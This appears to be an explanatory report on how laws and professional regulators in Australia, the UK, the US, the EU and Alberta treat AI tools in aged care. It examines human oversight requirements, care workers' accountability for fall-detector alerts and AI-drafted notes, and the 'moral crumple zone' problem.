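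The regulator's published plans focus on its own use of AI. The Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission's *Digital and Data Strategy 2026–2029* commits it to human oversight of decisions that affect older Australians and to training its own staff in AI. The Commission acknowledges there that AI is spreading through the sector and that the benefits and risks are not yet fully understood, but the strategy sets no equivalent rules for providers. The Commission's general approach is fairly lenient. Its *Regulatory Strategy 2025-26* (2025) promises support for providers that make their best efforts and manage the risks to older people effectively.

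More specific rules may follow. *Australia on the verge of an aged care AI boom* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the federal government is developing an AI framework for aged care as part of a five-year plan. ACSQHC (2026), the national commission on safety in healthcare, told a forum in May that tools were often spreading before there was robust evidence for them, and that gaps remained between general AI principles and their practical use in healthcare. The commission has published AI guidance for clinicians. The pain app is again the easiest case, because the Therapeutic Goods Administration regulates AI tools that meet its definition of a medical device.

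An AI tool that writes care records also brings the home under privacy law. HelloCare's *AI use for progress notes is causing serious privacy and clinical risks* (2026) describes aged care staff using tools such as ChatGPT for progress notes, and warns that providers could face action under both privacy and aged care law. The home may not know that its staff are using AI. If a provider bans these tools without offering an approved one, some tired workers will probably keep using them on their own phones.

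From 10 December 2026, amendments to the Privacy Act also require organisations covered by the Act to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. These decisions might include a rostering tool's decisions about casual workers or residents' care times, although some employee records are exempt from the Act. The new requirement does not give anyone the power to override a decision.

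### England and the United States

In England, the Care Quality Commission inspects care homes under 2014 regulations that require safe care, consent, good governance, accurate records and enough competent staff. Like the Australian standards, these cover AI without naming it. The medical device rules are based on older EU law, which lets developers certify much low-risk software themselves, so the pain app could face less outside scrutiny there than in the EU. Record writers may face more scrutiny than their makers expect, because guidance that NHS England published in 2025 treats AI scribes that summarise consultations as likely medical devices, though it was written for the health service, not care homes. The falls technology standards that health minister Merron has promised may set clearer rules for the fall detector.

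In the United States, the main federal rule that deals directly with AI in care is about discrimination. The rule, section 92.210 on "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024), applies to health programmes that receive federal money, including nursing homes paid through Medicare or Medicaid. According to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*, organisations must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use such tools for care. In October 2025 a federal court struck out parts of the wider regulation that dealt with gender identity. Section 92.210 is not among the provisions listed in a June notice, which confirms that the rest of the regulation remains in force (Federal Register, 2026). The rule protects people on grounds that include age and disability, so a home that relied on face scans for residents with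 Parkinson's disease could have to explain what it had done about the risk. The rule would not help if the app were equally inaccurate for everyone, and it doesn't require a competent overseer.

American states have added narrower rules. A Texas law that took effect in September 2025 allows health practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. The law applies to licensed practitioners, so it offers little guidance for an aide who checks a drafted care note. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline and the terms of employment, and has banned uses that discriminate. These rules could cover a rostering tool in a nursing home. A company with homes in both states would have different duties for the same software.

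### Can a rule make people notice errors?

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, has made the best-known objection to laws of this kind. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some stressed that officials could depart from its advice, and others required people's involvement to be "meaningful". Green argued that they all assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, though the evidence suggests they often can't. He also warned that oversight rules make faulty tools look safe and let a government defend an algorithm it should never have bought by pointing to the person who signs off its results.

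Much of the evidence from care supports Green's objection, including the Ohio State experiment with misleading predictions and the British social workers who noticed errors in their colleagues' AI-drafted notes but not in their own. But oversight can also work, as it did when the Swedish care worker switched off the alarm in an empty room. The objection is strongest when the overseer has only the output to go on, and much weaker when she can check in person.

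Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it relies on more than vigilance. Article 14 covers the tool's design as well as the person using it, and other articles require developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable data and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Article 26 requires training, authority and support for the people who oversee the tool. A developer could comply by making the pain app show the nurse which signs the worker recorded, and by replacing "no pain" with "few signs observed". These changes would make errors easier to catch without requiring anyone to be more alert.

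The reply is good as far as the text of the law goes, and the requirement for authority is probably its most useful part. It rules out the arrangement Sucharitrak describes, in which a nursing assistant is supposedly in charge of a tool she cannot overrule. A home would have to give her the power to act or name somebody who has it.

However, the reply covers only high-risk systems, and the exception for older systems excludes many of those. The reply also does not answer Green's main point, because a home can appoint a trained nurse with full authority who still misses most of the errors. The Act requires the developer to make oversight possible and the home to choose suitable people, but Articles 14 and 26 do not require either of them to measure how many errors those people catch.

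Green proposed reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would then review the case. Public review would be excessive for a private care home that wants a fall detector, but the demand for evidence would suit it. The developer could give nurses 20 stored assessments, five of them with a wrong category, and report how many of the five they questioned. If the nurses caught only one, the home would know it needed a better display, more staff time or a different tool.

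The existing law allows such a test. The Omnibus requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 26 as well as Article 14, and these could treat "necessary competence" as something a home has to demonstrate. They would apply only to high-risk tools, so the test would be voluntary for a home using the record writer.

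## Professional rules for the worker, and who is held responsible

The AI Act puts its duties on the care home. Professional regulators deal with individuals, and can discipline them or stop them from working. Most of these regulators do not cover care workers, but the Canadian province of Alberta has regulated its health care aides since 2 February 2026, and the regulator has issued a guideline on AI for them.

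### Alberta's guideline for health care aides

Health care aides in Alberta must now register with the College of Licensed Practical Nurses and Health Care Aides of Alberta (CLHA). The college also sets their standards of practice and conduct, according to the Government of Alberta's *Health care aide program*. In a local newspaper article, *Provincial health care aids to be regulated in 2026*, Smith (2025) reported that no other province had regulated aides and that the Alberta Union of Provincial Employees was optimistic about the change.

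CLHA's *Artificial Intelligence Use in HCA Practice* (2025) took effect on the same day as regulation. Its expectations on consent are fairly modest. Before using a tool, an aide should address any concerns the client has about it or refer the client to a supervisor. To protect privacy, aides should use only tools that their employer has approved and report possible breaches as soon as they can. They should tell their supervisor if a tool gives a wrong answer, and may ask the supervisor how to recognise bias. They should also review any note that AI wrote or helped to write, because errors in a record can count as unprofessional conduct.

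These instructions are sensible, and a new aide could follow most of them. The guideline's statement on accountability is much broader. CLHA holds aides responsible for their decisions, their use of AI and the client's well-being, whatever technology they use. It took the statement's main sentence from 2020 standards for licensed practical nurses, who have more training and authority than aides, though the aides' own standards use similar words.

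The guideline does not mention a right to refuse a tool or time to check its output, and it has no advice on alerts. This is probably because its examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT for generative AI, and software that flags suspicious access to patient records for predictive AI. It offers little help to an aide whose main problem is handling a fall detector's alerts all night.

She would have to look instead at CLHA's *Standards of Practice for Health Care Aides in Alberta* (2025), which the college can enforce through discipline. Aides must respond as needed, including in emergencies, report changes in a client's health and document their work accurately. An employer's policy does not replace these duties, so an aide who ignored a sensor because a manager told her to may not have a complete defence.

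### What regulators ask of nurses

The College of Registered Nurses of Alberta (CRNA) has a much longer document for registered nurses in the same province, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In Australia, guidance from the national regulator, Ahpra, covers all registered health practitioners under the title *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare*. The Nursing and Midwifery Board of Australia's *Applying your code of conduct to evolving technologies* (2024) directs nurses to the Ahpra guidance.

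| Subject | Aides, Alberta | Registered nurses, Alberta | Registered practitioners, Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Address concerns or refer the client to a supervisor | Informed consent before each use, with a right to opt out later | Informed consent if the tool needs the patient's personal data |
| Privacy | Use employer-approved tools and report breaches | Never put identifying data into a public tool | Know where data go and whether they train the AI |
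| Checking | Tell the supervisor about wrong results | Compare the output with one's own assessment and clinical guidelines | Apply human judgement to any output and understand the tool's limits |
| Supervision | Raise concerns with the supervisor | If in charge of AI use, make sure someone monitors the tools employees use | Know the employer's arrangements for overseeing AI |
| Records | Review AI-written notes for accuracy | Record the tool, its suggestion and how the nurse verified it | Check AI-written records for accuracy and relevance |

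Nurses have more duties, but they also get more guidance. CRNA gives them a sample chart entry in which software suggests a urinary tract infection and the nurse compares this with her own findings before consulting a nurse practitioner. If a nurse cannot verify an output herself, CRNA advises her to seek guarantees from her employer or the vendor. CRNA also tells nurses to keep up basic skills such as calculating doses, one of the few professional rules that directly address deskilling.

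Some of this advice would be hard to follow in a care home. Asking for consent before each use makes sense for a tool that records a conversation, but not for a bedside sensor that runs all night. CRNA also advises deleting the source recording once someone has validated an AI transcription, partly because the AI's version may contradict the final note and could become evidence in a legal case. Deletion protects the resident's privacy, but if a worker later faces a complaint about a wrong note, the recording might have been the only proof that the software introduced the error.

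Ahpra requires practitioners to have suitable professional indemnity insurance and to ask their insurer if they are unsure whether it covers AI tools. Its approach to accountability is otherwise much like Alberta's. Practitioners are just as responsible for checking a tool's output when the medical device regulator has approved the tool.

Provision 4 of the American Nurses Association's code of ethics holds nurses accountable for their practice "even in instances of system or technology failure", though it accepts that an institution may sometimes share responsibility. *The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (American Nurses Association, 2022) also calls for regulation that would hold developers morally accountable, but the association's own code binds only nurses. An expert meeting the association convened in April 2026 listed unclear accountability and liability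 among the main risks of AI (American Nurses Association, 2026).

State law does little to fill this gap. For *Regulating at the AI frontier*, Galatzan, Johnson and colleagues (2025) searched the laws of the 50 US states and the District of Columbia up to March 2025. Twelve had enacted AI laws relevant to healthcare, and six of those dealt directly with nursing or care delivery. Protections for nurses' professional judgement appeared only in proposed bills, in five states. Galatzan and colleagues warn that nurses may be held responsible for AI outputs they did not design, do not fully understand and cannot override.

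One of those bills, in Minnesota, would stop hospitals from using technology that limits a registered nurse's independent judgement. As drafted, this provision would not protect nurses in care homes or nursing assistants in any setting.

In the United Kingdom, *The Code* of the Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC) sets the standards for nurses, midwives and nursing associates. The NMC is rewriting it for the first time in more than a decade, and the proposals cover the safe use of AI (NMC, 2026). It has postponed the start of its public consultation from September to the end of November (NMC, *Future Standards*).

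### Workers with no professional regulator

England has no register for care workers, although Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland register them with their own social care bodies. The duties of a care worker in England around AI therefore come mostly from her contract, her employer's policies and the general law. If her employer has no AI policy, nobody may have told her to check a note drafted by AI.

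In the United States, nursing assistants have no professional college, but states keep registries of them. If a state finds that an assistant neglected a nursing home resident, it records the finding on the registry, and nursing homes cannot employ her. Under federal law, the state must not make a finding of neglect if she shows that factors beyond her control caused it. Frequent false alerts on an understaffed shift could be such a factor.

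Australia is between these two systems. Its Aged Care Code of Conduct applies to providers and to care workers, whether or not the workers belong to a registered profession. The Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission enforces it and can ban a person from working in aged care. Workers must provide care safely and competently, respect privacy, act honestly and promptly raise concerns about anything that may affect the quality or safety of care.

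The code does not mention AI, but these duties apply when workers use it. A care worker who pastes a resident's details into a public chatbot could breach the privacy duty, and one who knows that a sensor keeps missing falls should report it. Ahpra's guidance tells practitioners to learn how a tool was tested and when not to use it, but the code has no such instruction. If a nurse and a care worker in the same home use the same pain app, only the nurse has a professional regulator's guidance on understanding its limits.

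One advantage of the Australian code over Alberta's rules for aides is that it also binds the provider, so an investigator can apply the same duty to a worker who reported a faulty sensor and to a manager who ignored her report.

### The thirtieth alert

Suppose a fall detector in an Alberta care home has sent a care worker's phone 29 false alarms in one night. At 4.40 am the phone sounds again while she is changing a resident's wet bed, and she dismisses the alert. At 6 am a colleague finds a man on his bedroom floor with a broken hip.

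If the detector performed as in the South Australian example, only about one alert in 79 would be real, so the worker was almost certainly right to think this one was false. But going to look takes about five minutes, and most people would walk down a corridor for a one in 79 chance that somebody was lying there injured. At the same rate, a worker who ignored every alert on a night with 30 of them would have about a one in three chance of missing a real fall.

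Answering all 30 alerts would take two and a half hours, time the other residents also need. A disciplinary panel may look only at the thirtieth alert and conclude that the worker should have gone, although no one on that shift could have answered every alert and also finished the care.

The worker owed the resident a response, because the standard requires aides to respond as needed. If she was holding up another resident who would have fallen without her, she was right to stay but should have called a colleague. If she was free to go and chose not to, she probably breached the standard. Marking the alert as "checked" without checking would have been worst, because it would have given her colleagues a reason not to look. She should also have told the nurse earlier in the night that she could not keep up.

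**The nurse in charge** remains accountable for the residents' overall care under rules like the American delegation guidelines. Once she knew about the false alerts, she owed the worker a decision, such as sharing the alerts with another floor, starting regular rounds or calling a manager. CRNA advises nurses to watch for unaddressed reports of malfunction and notify the right people. If nobody told her and she was dealing with an emergency elsewhere, she has a better defence, but she would still have to explain why she did not ask how the night was going.

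**The provider** had the most information and power. It could check its alert log to see whether nights with 29 false alerts were normal, and it decided how many people were on the shift. Apart from its legal duties to run the home safely, it should have named a verifier with enough time for the job, as Min and Min propose. They acknowledge that this does not settle legal liability.

In Canada, as in the United States, Britain and Australia, an employer is generally liable for an employee's negligence at work. The man's family would therefore probably sue the home, and its insurer would pay any damages. The worker could still lose her job and, in Alberta, her registration.

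**The developer** has a good defence, because on this occasion its product detected the fall and sent the alert. But a detector that produces 29 false alerts for each real one may still be badly designed, and the developer owed the home honest information about false alerts and help to reduce them. The family might have to prove that the design was negligent, which would require access to test data and an expert witness. Injured people in the European Union may have an easier claim under a new product liability law, which treats software as a product if it goes on sale after 9 December 2026. They must show a defect and a link to the injury, but not carelessness, and courts can presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

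### The moral crumple zone and the liability sink

The alert log would make the worker appear to be at fault, rather than the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes this pattern in other industries, drawing on accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over a system takes the blame for its failure. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, summarises the idea as protecting the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

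One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after the plane's speed sensors iced over, and the pilots lost control. Elish argues that the main causes lay in the interaction between the crew and the automation, which no certification covered. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised, so only the pilots could be found to have failed. Similarly, tests of a fall detector may check whether it recognises falls but not whether staff can cope with its alerts.

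*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to healthcare. If a medical chatbot recommends a drug that is dangerous for a patient, the blame falls on the nurse whose job is to catch its mistakes. Australia's health department similarly responded to complaints about its home care algorithm by stressing the assessor's role in entering the answers, according to The Medical Republic.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, warn that clinicians could unfairly bear legal liability for errors over which they have limited control. They focus on AI that supports clinical decisions, where a clinician's involvement makes it easy to trace the harm to that person.

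Care workers fit the "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for a system's failure, better than the "liability sink", where a person bears the legal liability for it. They earn too little to be worth suing, and their employers are usually liable for their negligence. But care workers can be dismissed or put on a registry more easily than a developer can be held to account, and they rarely have a professional indemnity insurer or a lawyer to argue that the system was at fault.

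Neither argument shows how often this happens. Elish drew on a few famous accidents, and investigators of ordinary falls in care homes seldom publish their findings. Regulators could help by counting how many incidents involving AI end in action against a worker, a provider or a developer.

Courts are only beginning to deal with such questions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota allowed part of a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. Families allege that the company used an algorithm to cut off payment for older patients' nursing home care, against their doctors' advice. The surviving claims were against the company for breaking its contract with patients, not against the employees who applied the algorithm's predictions. *Toward a human-centered digital ecosystem*, a July 2026 article on infection monitoring in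 hospitals, still describes the division of liability between developers, hospitals and frontline staff as legally ambiguous.

### Does responsibility make people check?

There is a good case for holding the worker responsible. If nobody is personally accountable for dismissing an alert or signing a false note, some people will stop checking, and residents who cannot speak for themselves will suffer most. Being responsible for a resident's care also gives a worker a stronger claim to time, training and a say over the tools.

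In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), doctors reviewed AI-drafted reports about patients with chronic diseases. They raised only one minor concern across 24 cases but still felt they had to read everything, because they were accountable for patients' safety. A better interface did not change this. Being accountable kept the doctors checking thoroughly, but this used up most of the time the tool might have saved.

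British social workers are accountable for the AI notes they approve, yet some spent only about two minutes on a check. Doctors in a study who have only a few reports can read them all. People who are held responsible seem to check carefully when they have time, but a care worker on their thirtieth alert does not have that time.

It can also encourage people to obey the tool instead of checking it. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged doctors who had received AI advice. Participants considered doctors who accepted the advice less liable, even when it recommended non-standard care. *Explainability matters* (2025) likewise argues that following the machine's recommendation seems legally safer. The infection monitoring article disagrees, warning that doctors risk liability if they follow unusual AI advice and a patient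 is harmed. Courts apply professional standards with the help of expert witnesses, so the experiment is better evidence of how juries might react than of what judges would decide.

Staff also worry about legal liability. In *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, clinicians feared that patients' families could sue them for ignoring a model's warning or acting on it too slowly. One thought the liability would be smaller if a whole care team could see the risk score. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, a British interview study, three of 20 professionals worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI recommendation. Two others thought AI could help them document and defend their decisions.

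Following a fall alert does little harm beyond the lost time, since the worker only has to go and look. Accepting a pain score is more dangerous. A care worker who fears blame may feel safer recording the app's "no pain" than writing that she disagrees, although her disagreement is the most useful thing she could add.

Responsibility would work better if it matched what each person controls. A care worker can reasonably answer for whether she responded to alerts when she was free, recorded honestly what she did and reported a tool she thought was failing, but not for the number of alerts or colleagues on the shift.

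A home could write this into its procedures before it switches on a detector. It could require the nurse in charge to step in after ten false alerts in a night, either by sharing out the alerts or by replacing them with regular rounds. Under that rule, the nurse in the example would have had to act 20 alerts before the man fell. The home could also protect workers from discipline for reporting that they can't keep up.
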